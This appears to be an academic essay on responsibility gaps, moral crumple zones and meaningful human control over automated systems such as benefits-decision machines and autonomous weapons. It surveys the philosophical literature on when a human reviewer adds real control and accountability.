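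Active responsibility is the duty to notice and prevent harm before it happens. People may fail in this duty, as when the manager of a software company sincerely believes that her product's effects on privacy are somebody else's job, or when soldiers know they must use a weapon lawfully but lack the training to resist pressure to misuse it.

The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* objects that this list groups together problems with different causes and solutions. For instance, a government that makes its software's decisions explainable may improve public accountability and still leave no one to blame for a disaster. The objection is fair if the four are treated as one problem, but the differences are useful to an office deciding whether to employ a reviewer, because a reviewer might fill one gap and not another.

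Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), described a further gap, between the wish to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it. He cited evidence that people in every known society punish wrongdoers, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they base the punishment more on the offender's guilt than on the punishment's likely effects. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. But retributive punishment requires at least gross negligence, and a manufacturer whose robot learned to do something unforeseeable may not have been negligent at all. Where some blame is due, it may be divided into small shares among a large team and fall well short of the harm.

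Danaher worried about what people do when they want to punish someone but no one deserves it. They may lose faith in the law, or they may find a scapegoat. He did not claim that guilty people would go free, and a strict retributivist has no objection to punishing no one if no one deserves it. Compensation is much less of a problem, because the law can make a company pay for harm without proof of fault, and insurance can cover the rest. The claimant who lost her flat can therefore get her money even if no one was to blame.

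### Doubts about the gap

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) denies that machines create responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a responsible human, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fit subject of blame, then nobody is to blame, and it is a mistake to demand that someone should be. A person whose house is destroyed by a storm may also want someone to blame, but we do not say that storms create responsibility gaps.

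One reply is that machines differ from storms. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich holds that a gap exists only if something with minimal agency does what no one is responsible for, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. This explains why a machine's wrongful refusal of a claim, which a clerk could also have made, is more troubling than bad weather. It also limits how many gaps there are. If we would not have blamed a careful clerk for refusing the claim on the same evidence, the machine has not removed any blame. Himmelreich does not think autonomous weapons, the case Sparrow cared about most, meet his conditions. He argued in 2019 that commanders can have enough control over these weapons to be responsible for the harm they do.

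*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that responsibility does not require control at the time of the harm. For example, a man with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure, and injures a cyclist. He is responsible because he knowingly took the risk, even though he had no control of the car when it hit her. Sparrow doubted that a commander is responsible for child soldiers, because he does not control them, but the chapter treats it as obvious that an officer who arms a child is responsible for the civilians the child kills. The same reasoning applies to people who use self-driving cars or autonomous weapons, since they know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen, even if they do not know when.

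This is a good answer to Matthias's point about statistics. The head of the benefits office knows that the machine will get about 400 claims wrong, though not which ones, and she chose to use it anyway. She can hardly say that the errors have nothing to do with her. But she is not necessarily to blame for each of them. The driver took a risk he should not have taken, whereas she may have tested the machine thoroughly and found that it made fewer errors than her clerks. In that case she still has to answer for the errors, but she can justify using the machine. The chapter also concedes that a gap in responsibility remains if the harm was of a kind no one could have foreseen.

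Others accept that there are gaps but not that they matter much. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe it, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's view is that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that we accept this if the builders kept the risk as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we know what reasonable care looks like for a bridge, but that this is disputed for AI. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that those who worry about gaps need to explain more clearly when gaps arise and why they would be bad. Kiener (2025) instead holds that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes.

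A few philosophers welcome some responsibility gaps. Danaher (2022) considers tragic choices, which leave a moral stain whatever one does, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People who make such choices suffer for it, and he argues that handing some of them to machines would spare people that burden, but only if we accept that no one is then responsible. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) go further, arguing that it is bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing even if the choice was not tragic and the person feels no distress. They conclude that there is always some reason to prefer a decision maker that cannot be responsible.

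These arguments concern the burden that responsibility places on the person who bears it. A claimant has the opposite interest, since she loses something if no one has to answer to her. Danaher claims only that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, and a wrong refusal caused by a student loan is a poor example of a welcome gap, because the case had a right answer that somebody should have found. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring's reason does apply to the benefits office, but it seems weak. It would equally be a reason to let a clerk refuse claims anonymously if that removed the clerk's responsibility, and few people would accept that.

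### Whether a reviewer closes the gap

If there is a responsibility gap for at least some errors, the usual remedy is to put a reviewer in the loop and make the reviewer responsible. Most writers on such gaps say little about whether this works, though Matthias and Sparrow both considered it briefly.

Matthias's example was a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. He called having an expert verify each diagnosis a "trivial solution", since nobody would need the machine if such experts were available. That doesn't hold in general, because offices also use machines to save money, and the benefits office could find people to check its claims. But Matthias also argued more generally, much as Wiener did, that people may be too slow or know too little to supervise the machine.

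Sparrow thought human approval of each attack would avoid his problem in the short to medium term. He expected armies to abandon it eventually, because battles would become too fast and enemies would jam the link to the operator. He also noticed that approval might not be enough even while armies still required it. If an AI wrongly marks an icon as hostile and a fighter pilot fires at it, it is not clear that the pilot is responsible for the death.

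The benefits office faces the same dilemma. Reviewers who can read the file, understand the recommendation and reject it have the control and knowledge that Matthias required. They can be responsible for the decision much as a clerk would be, but they need nearly as much time as a clerk. If reviewers have three minutes per claim and see only the word "refuse", they lack that control and knowledge, and by Matthias's first premise they are no more responsible for the errors than the programmers are. The office then either leaves the responsibility gap open or blames someone who does not deserve it.

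There are cases in between. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a soldier who orders a drone to fire after it reports that it has found a terror suspect. The drone has a manufacturing defect, and the man it kills is someone else. Most people would say the soldier bears some responsibility, but less than if he had found the man himself and shot him with a pistol. Similarly, a reviewer with partial knowledge may close part of the responsibility gap. Theories of meaningful human control address how much control and knowledge is enough.

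### Moral crumple zones

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed, and had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had not programmed it to recognise jaywalkers, so the system spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as long as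 a person takes to react. The employee had been looking down since about six seconds before the impact, allegedly at a phone. The employee was held criminally liable and Uber was not, although investigators had also found a poor safety culture at the company.

The employee was partly to blame, because watching the road was the whole job. But a person can be at fault and still serve as a moral crumple zone, as long as they take much more of the blame than their share. Uber had designed a job that required someone to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do, and a warning system whose warning came too late to help. If no one had been at the wheel, the public and the prosecutors would have had to look at the company. In that respect, the human in the car made it harder to hold the right people responsible.

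A company might reply that its operators agreed to the job. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose a similar arrangement for war, in which a person accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous system does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. This may suit a general or a minister, who can turn the office down and has some power over how the system is used. It is a poor fit for a benefits reviewer, who gets no prestige and may need the wages. The agreement makes it fair to demand an explanation or a resignation, but it cannot make even a general guilty of something unforeseeable. Danaher (2016) recalls the case of the Japanese commander Tomoyuki Yamashita. The Allies executed him for his troops' crimes although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know of them, and many people have thought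 the execution unjust.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke gives a more promising answer to Sparrow by dividing responsibility along the chain of command. In the benefits office, reviewers would be responsible for what they could have noticed, the manager for how little time the reviewers had, and the developers for the fault with student loans.

### Feeling responsible

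Even if reviewers are not responsible for an error, they may feel that they are. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this feeling depends on having a choice. They put 274 people in charge of a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather, and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It always left the correct action available, except on the last flight, where every action led to a crash so that everyone would experience at least one. The participants then rated how responsible they were on a seven-point scale.

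People with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. Between two, four and six actions there was no significant difference. Having only one action also led to better decisions, as one would expect when the AI was never wrong, but cutting six actions to four or two brought no detectable improvement. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. They held the developer about equally responsible in every group. (The paper is inconsistent about the AI itself. Its abstract reports no change, while its results include a significant difference between one action and six.)

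Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, and their results show why. Nobody could have prevented the crash on the last flight, whether they had six actions to choose from or one. Yet people with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. It seems that a second action may be enough to make people feel responsible, even when neither action would have helped.

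The participants were laypeople and no real drone crashed, so professionals may feel responsibility differently. But if they respond similarly, a benefits reviewer with one button for "approve" and another for "reject" could feel fully responsible for errors they had no way to detect. An office could then mistake the reviewer's willingness to accept blame for proof that it had closed the responsibility gap.

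### Responsibility against explanation

Chiodo and colleagues argue that giving the human more influence creates a different problem. They describe human review using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. If x is the claim and f is the function that turns each question into the person's answer, there are three main arrangements.

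In *trivial monitoring*, the output T(x) does not depend on f, except that the person can stop the process. For example, a reviewer may only be able to release or block a refusal letter. In *endpoint action*, the machine prepares some material g(x), asks one question about it, and outputs the answer, f(g(x)). For example, a reviewer may receive a summary of the file and then choose the outcome. In *involved interaction*, the machine asks several questions, and each can depend on earlier answers. It might ask whether a deposit of £3,000 was a loan, then use the answer to decide what to ask about the claimant's rent.

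Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. The process becomes several small black boxes instead of a large one. In the benefits office, the question about the £3,000 might well have exposed the fault with student loans. But they argue that there is an "unavoidable" trade-off between explanation and responsibility, since the same back-and-forth makes it harder to say whose contribution caused an error. The human's part is easy to identify when it is a single decision at the end, but it may be impossible to disentangle after twenty questions and answers.

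The formal definitions do not prove that there is a trade-off between involving reviewers more and being able to attribute outcomes to them. The case for it rests on an informal argument that causes are hard to trace through a long exchange, and good records might sometimes make this easier. The argument also concerns how easily we can attribute an outcome to someone, which is different from whether they deserve the blame. Under trivial monitoring, it is clear that the reviewer let the letter go out, but they may not have known it was wrong. Involved interaction gives reviewers more of the knowledge that responsibility requires, but makes their share in the outcome harder to measure. An office therefore has reason to design the work differently depending on whether it wants to identify a culprit easily or choose one fairly.

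Chiodo and colleagues recognise this danger and do not want courts to pick the person who is easiest to identify. They suggest that courts borrow from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. No one could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. This could work well for compensation but would work less well for blame, since contributing 20% of the inputs does not show that someone did anything wrong.

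### Which kinds of responsibility need a reviewer

Responsibility passes the equal-performance test because someone still has to answer for the remaining errors. People who have to answer for errors may take more care. If Sparrow is right, accountability also matters apart from its effects, because we owe it to the people we harm.

The unknown-presence test separates blame from accountability. A careless reviewer is blameworthy even if no one ever identifies them. Accountability requires explaining the decision to claimants, which even a conscientious reviewer cannot do while remaining secret.

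The inactive-human test gives a less clear result. Reviewers who read every file and could have objected are responsible for what they approved, even if they never disagreed. Reviewers who rubber-stamped files may be to blame for doing so if they had time to review them properly. If they did not have time, whoever set the pace is to blame, but the reviewers' signatures make that harder to see.

The other-place test matters most here, because most kinds of responsibility can rest with someone other than a reviewer.

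| What is owed | Who could provide it in the benefits office | Is a reviewer in the loop necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The office or an insurer | No |
| Culpability, where someone did wrong | Whoever was careless, such as a developer who never tested how the machine treats loans | No, unless the wrong lies in judging the individual claim |
| Moral accountability | A reviewer, or an appeals officer who decides the claim afresh | Only if no one can undo the decision in time |
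| Public accountability | The head of the office, with the power to make contractors disclose how the system works | No |
| Active responsibility | Developers, managers and auditors | No, though a reviewer may notice problems |

Blaming reviewers makes particularly little sense for the 300 errors caused by student loans. One person or team made the mistake behind all of them, and others failed to test for it. If the office blames the reviewer of each claim, it treats one serious failure as 300 small ones and may never find its source. Some of the other 100 errors may be nobody's fault, like some of the errors a careful clerk would make.

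Moral accountability is the hardest to move elsewhere. An appeals officer reviewing a machine's refusal can often only guess why the machine made it. But an officer who decides the claim again can give the claimant their own reasons, and she may not much care about the old decision once it no longer has any effect. This works only if the appeal comes before she loses her flat. An appeal cannot help someone whom a weapon has already killed. For anyone to have reasons for that death and answer for it, they must have had those reasons before the weapon fired. The commander who authorised the attack could still be that person, but only if the commander knew enough about whom it would kill.

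## How much control a human needs

Most reviewers have only partial control over a claim, as do most commanders over an attack they approve in advance. Control that is enough for moral responsibility, rather than merely nominal, is usually called "meaningful human control". Campaigners used the phrase for years before anyone worked out in detail what it required.

### From weapons to everything else

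Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group. In 2013 Moyes called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons and argued that efforts to prohibit them should centre on a "robust definition of meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 did little to define the term, which may have helped it spread. Governments that would never have backed a ban could agree that humans should stay in control without agreeing on what control meant.

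Others tried to specify what control requires. The think tank CNAS (2015) included the design and testing of a weapon and the training of its operators. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, developed the idea for a UN meeting of experts. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports that Roff and Moyes asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the chance for a person to act in time, and some standard of accountability. The list is sensible but leaves open how much of each is enough and why together they amount to control.

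Negotiators in Geneva have since moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political. In April 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blamed much of the deadlock in the talks on states' habit of using meaningful human control to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. By then researchers had also applied the idea to driverless cars, robotic surgery and medical diagnosis.

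### Guidance control

Most of these researchers build on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. They started from a theory of responsibility that has nothing to do with machines. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that to be responsible for their everyday actions, people need "guidance control", which has two parts.

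One part is that the mechanism producing the action must respond to reasons. An agoraphobic may see someone in the street who needs help and know that she should go out, but be unable to. Her phobia would keep her indoors however strong the reason to leave. If someone stays in out of laziness, his way of deciding would still have led him outside for a strong enough reason, such as a fire in his kitchen. Fischer and Ravizza require only that the mechanism recognise reasons in a good range of circumstances and lead the person to act on them in some.

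The mechanism must also be the person's own. A brainwashed man may respond flexibly to reasons, but someone else put that way of responding into him. People make a mechanism their own by seeing that it affects the world and that others may fairly blame or praise them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He cannot blame the coin, because he knows it is random and he chose to rely on it.

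A coin is a device outside the head, and the two philosophers apply the same idea to more complicated devices. They treat an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and ask whether the people and the machine together respond to reasons, and whether anyone owns the result. This step relies on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. A compatibilist can count a machine among those causes. If responsibility instead required a special human power to escape ordinary causes, it might well end wherever a machine took over.

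### Tracking

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They took the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which knowing something depends partly on what one would believe if the facts were different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

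For the benefits office, tracking a claimant's income requires two things to be true:

- If her income were over the limit, the machine would recommend "refuse".
- If her income were not over the limit, the machine would not recommend "refuse" on that ground.

The machine that counts student loans as income passes the first and fails the second. The office could discover this by taking 200 claims that the machine rightly refused because of a large deposit of wages, and changing only the source of the deposit to a student loan. A machine that tracked income would change its recommendation every time, but this one never would. Its overall error rate is still 4%, because most claimants have no student loan, so an office that looked only at accuracy might think the machine was fine.

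The system also has to follow the reasons themselves when they change. If Parliament decides that money from a relative no longer counts as income, the right answer changes even though the claimant's circumstances haven't. A machine that keeps applying the old rule is no longer tracking the relevant reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a system be reliable enough for its purpose, and they allow for machines that work with probabilities. The reasons it tracks need not be its operator's. A driverless car should follow the traffic laws even if its passenger is in a hurry, and a benefits machine should follow the benefits rules even if the reviewer would like to be stricter. They also note that designers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A car that copes badly with cyclists may be acceptable on a road with separate lanes. Similarly, the office could leave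 the machine's reasoning alone and add a question to the claim form asking where each deposit came from, as long as the machine excludes the loans before adding up the income.

### Tracing

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

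The human need not be present when the harm happens. Modern aircraft have collision avoidance systems that swerve faster than a pilot could. Van den Hoven holds that pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. If they skip the check and then cannot do what they ought to, their responsibility traces back to that failure. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if those people fail them, responsibility may trace back further.

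Tracing requires a single person to meet both demands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in either group meets both demands. The same could easily happen at the benefits office. The developer knows that the machine adds up every deposit, but assumes that the office will catch the loans. The manager accepts responsibility for the refusals, but assumes that any competent machine can recognise a loan. Both may be conscientious, yet 300 claimants lose money because neither told the other what they were assuming.

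Tracing can therefore help prevent harm as well as identify who is to blame afterwards. If the manager had known what the developer knew, she would have had both the knowledge and the motive to fix the fault before anyone lost money.

### A human who adds no control

Suppose the office adds a reviewer who has three minutes per claim and sees only the machine's recommendation. The reviewer would approve "refuse" whether the deposit came from an employer or a student loan company, so all 200 altered files would come out as before and tracking would not improve. The reviewer also does not know what the machine gets wrong, so they cannot be the person tracing requires. They may well *feel* responsible, as people did in the drone experiment, but that meets only half of the tracing condition. If nobody else in the office understands the machine, the system fails both conditions even though a human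 reviews all 10,000 claims.

Now suppose the office dismisses the reviewer. The machine settles only claims from people with one employer and complete payroll records, and clerks settle the rest without it. The manager tests the machine with altered files for each fact that the rules make relevant, and repeats the tests whenever the rules change. She knows which errors remain, her name is on the letters, and she can stop the machine. No human takes part in the claims the machine settles, yet the results depend on the right facts and can be traced to someone who understands them. An account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls this "prior control", in which people make the moral decisions before the problem arises.

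So a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, and may not be necessary for it either. The second claim is tentative because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions, and a system that meets both might still lack something that meaningful control requires. They conclude that highly autonomous weapons *could* be under meaningful human control one day, if the technology and institutions improve and armies use them only for the right operations. They thought the robots of 2018 fell short, particularly in telling civilians from fighters.

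### Whose reasons the system must track

Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control, since it does what the commander wants and she is clearly to blame. This is hard to reconcile with their first condition, because the relevant moral reasons in that battle were reasons to spare civilians, and the weapon did not respond to them.

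In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) traces the trouble to two meanings of "reason". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as Alida's belief that it will rain, which leads her to take an umbrella. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If it is not going to rain, Alida has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Engineers who want to build a system that tracks reasons need to know which kind it should track. Much of the literature had settled on intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

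Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because the theory of guidance control needs normative reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her. We say she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop. On this reading, the unlawful commander's weapon fails the tracking condition. So does a benefits machine that a minister has quietly tuned to refuse valid claims and save money, even if it does exactly what the minister wants.

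But then tracking cannot tell us who is responsible. Some of its supporters had hoped to identify the responsible person by looking at whose reasons a system follows. Veluwenkamp points out that many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that if a fact is a reason for one person, it is a reason for anyone in the same position. On these theories, no set of reasons belongs to the operator and not the designer. One could reject such theories, or go back to motivating reasons and give up the support of guidance control. He prefers to use tracking to describe how the system should behave and tracing alone to determine who is responsible for it.

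That seems the best repair, and not only for utilitarians. The reason to pay a qualifying claimant comes from the rules and her need. It is the same reason for the reviewer, the manager and the developer, so nobody could use it to identify the responsible person. The repair also covers the commander's case. Her weapon failed to track the reasons that mattered, but the attack traces to her because she used the weapon knowing this.

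Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that a system should follow only normative reasons. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his driverless car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. Veluwenkamp could answer that an adult's right to choose his own destination is itself a normative reason for the car to obey. This answer is consistent with his view, but somebody still has to decide how much that right weighs against the child's interests, which cannot be determined by a theory of control.

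### When the reasons do not settle the answer

Kozlovski's main objection is that the relevant reasons, even when properly weighed, often do not point to one result for the system to produce, as tracking assumes they do. He calls this underdetermination. The reasons make several options acceptable without showing that one is better or that they are exactly equal. In one of his examples, a commanding officer's soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages. Officers have responded to mutinies with anything from negotiation to executions. A programmer could give each consideration a numerical weight and calculate the best response, but the precision would be false, because nothing in the situation fixes how many units of deterrence are worth one unit of reconciliation.

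Supporters of tracking have proposed ways to handle conflicts between reasons. One is to rank them from long-term aims to immediate wishes, and let the immediate wish give way. In their example, a driver called Lucy asks to take the wheel and her car agrees, then takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. The ranking works here because nearly everyone puts Lucy's safety above her wish to drive. Kozlovski objects that the ranking assumes a common scale, which may not exist in hard cases.

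Tracing also becomes harder. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B. The doctor asks why, and learns that A is younger. That is a good reason to choose A, but there were also good reasons to choose B, and the explanation does not show why A's age outweighed them. The doctor can establish that the system did not use a *bad* reason, which Kozlovski grants may be enough to decide whether to blame her. But she still can't justify the choice to B's family, or honestly call the value judgement behind it her own.

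This objection doesn't apply to much of the benefits office's work, because the rules on income have answers that a machine either tracks or doesn't. It does apply to claims that depend on a fuzzy standard, such as "good reason" to miss an appointment. For those claims, it seems more modest and more accurate to require only that the machine rule out the answers that the reasons exclude. It should never refuse a woman who was in hospital, but it might leave the case of a man whose childminder cancelled to a person. Kozlovski notes that a system that makes no recommendation in such cases could become useless if they are common. An office could estimate how common they are by having several experienced officials judge the same files separately and counting how often they disagree, though some of the disagreements would be mistakes.

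### Compliance, dignity and responsibility

In 2024 the philosopher Linda Eggert raised three problems with the popular notion of meaningful human control: compliance, dignity and responsibility. Wilson and colleagues cite these problems and add that all three also arise in healthcare, finance and transport. Each poses a difficulty for tracking and tracing.

People often want human control so that a system will obey the law, but control does not guarantee compliance, as the unlawful commander shows. A system can also comply without human control. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* points out that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, only that weapons and the way armies use them comply with the law. A machine might comply by luck, just as the wolf program was right by luck until it had to classify a husky in the snow. Tracking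 makes compliance less fragile, so an office that cares only about compliance could reasonably ask for tracking and care little about the rest.

The account does not address dignity. A system can satisfy both conditions even if no person has ever considered the claimant as an individual. Anyone who thinks she is owed that consideration will say the two philosophers have described control over a process but left out this obligation to her.

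Tracing does better on responsibility. It ensures that someone is fit to answer for the system, which a signature alone does not. But that person is still not guilty of a harm that nobody could have foreseen, so tracing only narrows the responsibility gap.

### Limits set in advance

Wood accepts that weapons must be under meaningful human control, but thinks Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require too much of the machine. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold, which is a moral reason to turn the heating up. The thermostat has no information about this. Wood says he still controls the thermostat, and that if the colleague falls ill, he is at fault for forgetting. Likewise, a man who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where the bullets land, and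 he is grossly negligent in how he uses that control.

The example is less damaging than it looks. The two philosophers use "system" to mean the people and procedures as well as the device, and Wood and his thermostat together can respond to a sick colleague as long as Wood is there to turn the dial. In Wood's harder case, he can set the thermostat only in the early morning, so nothing in the room responds to the colleague for the rest of the day. Whether this still counts as control depends on whether we mean control of the device or of what happens to the colleague.

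Wood means control of the device, and he explains how a soldier can control a weapon that nobody can recall. He borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which someone carries out an attack, and the "policy loop", in which someone sets the rules for it, and he thinks humans need to be in the policy loop. For example, an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and vibration may be able to tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The soldier can limit its range, have it switch itself off after an hour, send it only where there are no farms or building sites, launch it at night when farmers are at home, and require all its sensors to agree before it fires. Each limit rules out some possible errors. If the soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and knows the weapon well enough to expect that result, Wood calls the weapon "will-extending".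 It carries out the soldier's decision, much as a grenade does, even though either weapon can kill someone the soldier did not know was there.

Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading". His main example, software that some armies use to recommend targets, keeps a human in the loop to approve them. Because the recommendation comes first, automation bias can leave the person merely passing on the software's choices. The software cannot fire at anything, yet Wood thinks it may erode human control more than a weapon that fires on its own.

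The contrast is a good one, but it is between two ways of using machines rather than two kinds of machine. Wood's soldier has studied the weapon and planned the mission, while his target-approver is barely paying attention. But a soldier could launch the same weapon after reading only a sales brochure, and an analyst could check the software's suggestions carefully and reject half of them. Wood concedes part of this, since he requires competence, assumes that armies act in good faith, and excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. Competence is a demanding requirement, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list several things a general would need to judge before each use, including where civilians might be, whether the weapon can obey the law in that place, whether anyone could switch it off, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. They doubted that commanders could yet do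 this reliably.

### Three roles for a live human

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think that limits set in advance are rarely enough. In their scheme, which Calvert summarises, the human has three roles:

- A *fail-safe actor* stops a malfunctioning weapon before it hits civilians.
- An *accountability attractor* is someone whom a court could fairly hold responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
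- A *moral agency enactor* ensures that a moral agent, and not a device, takes the decisions about people's lives, bodies and property.

Their case for the fail-safe actor is that machines make different mistakes from soldiers, whether or not they are worse on average. Image recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches, an error a person would spot at a glance. People with a veto will also block some lawful attacks, but that usually means only a missed target, whereas a wrongly permitted attack may kill a busload of children.

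Amoroso and Tamburrini want the level of human supervision to depend on the weapon. By default, a human should choose the target, alone or from a machine's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions, such as letting missile defences fire on their own while a person watches and can stop them. Amoroso and Tamburrini would rule out weapons that choose targets with no further human involvement, unless the time and place are so limited that each targeting decision can still be traced to a person.

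That exception brings them close to Wood. Both sides accept automatic missile defence, and both would worry about a weapon that circles a city all day. They disagree about the cases in between, and part of that disagreement is about facts. The Israeli Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours searching for enemy radar. Whoever launches it at noon cannot know whether the enemy will have parked a mobile radar next to a hospital by evening. Wood would answer with tighter limits on time and place. How well such limits can keep the launcher's knowledge up to date depends on the battlefield, and evidence about this could change either side's view.

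They also differ on what to do while that evidence is missing. Amoroso and Tamburrini put the burden on whoever wants less human control, and would forbid what states have not agreed to allow. Wood treats the uncertainty as one more risk for a competent commander to weigh, just as commanders already weigh the risks of artillery.

No evidence would settle their remaining disagreement. Wood thinks that a soldier who decides to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square has decided about each vehicle in it, and that the machine has decided nothing. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the soldier has decided only about a description, so if nobody knew that a particular vehicle was there, a link is missing between a human decision and the resulting deaths.

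In the benefits office, the first two roles do not require a reviewer for every claim. Incomes change over weeks, and the office can wait a fortnight between sending a refusal and stopping the money, which gives a claimant or an auditor time to object. The manager who tested the machine can answer for it. The third role is harder to reassign, because it depends on whether the manager's decision to refuse everyone over the income limit was already a decision about the woman who opens the letter. If it was, a reviewer would add nothing in this respect. Otherwise, better tests and tighter limits will not make it one.

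## Whether a machine's decision fails to respect a person

Suppose the manager's rule is sound, the machine applies it correctly, and the woman who receives the refusal letter does earn too much. She has no error to complain about or blame anyone for, but she may still object that the office stopped her money without anyone having thought about her. This objection is the strongest candidate for a non-instrumental reason to keep a human in the loop.

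### Bearing the moral weight

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) defends this objection at length. It builds on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's 1977 distinction between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits, such as a surgeon's skill, and some people deserve more of it than others. Recognition respect is giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat them. Everyone has the same claim to it, including a burglar awaiting sentence.

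Susienka's argument concerns grave decisions in relationships that already carry duties, such as those of a judge to a defendant, a doctor to a patient, or citizens to one another. Her examples include a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. In outline:

1. Anyone who decides something grave about a person in such a relationship owes that person recognition respect.
2. Recognition respect then requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. They must endorse the judgement as their own, for this particular person, and be aware of what it will mean for that person's life.
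3. An AI cannot do this.
4. A human who merely reports the AI's answer does not do it either.
5. So when an AI decides and a human passes the answer on, the decision subject does not receive the respect they are due, even if the answer is correct.

Susienka avoids the term "responsibility gap" because her complaint does not depend on anything having gone wrong. In her cases, someone with a duty to the defendant or the patient never took it up. She supports the second step by pointing out that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". We would worry about a judge who felt nothing when sending a man to prison for life, even if the sentence was right. She also does not think equal treatment is enough. A court that used the same unbiased machine to judge every defendant would treat them all alike, but none of them would be judged by someone who recognised them as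 an equal.

The fourth step allows people to consult a machine. Susienka objects to reporting its conclusion "without taking it up and endorsing it as our own". A doctor can probably endorse a diagnosis she could not have made herself if she knows how reliable the machine is, has checked for anything unusual about this patient, and is prepared to treat him on that basis.

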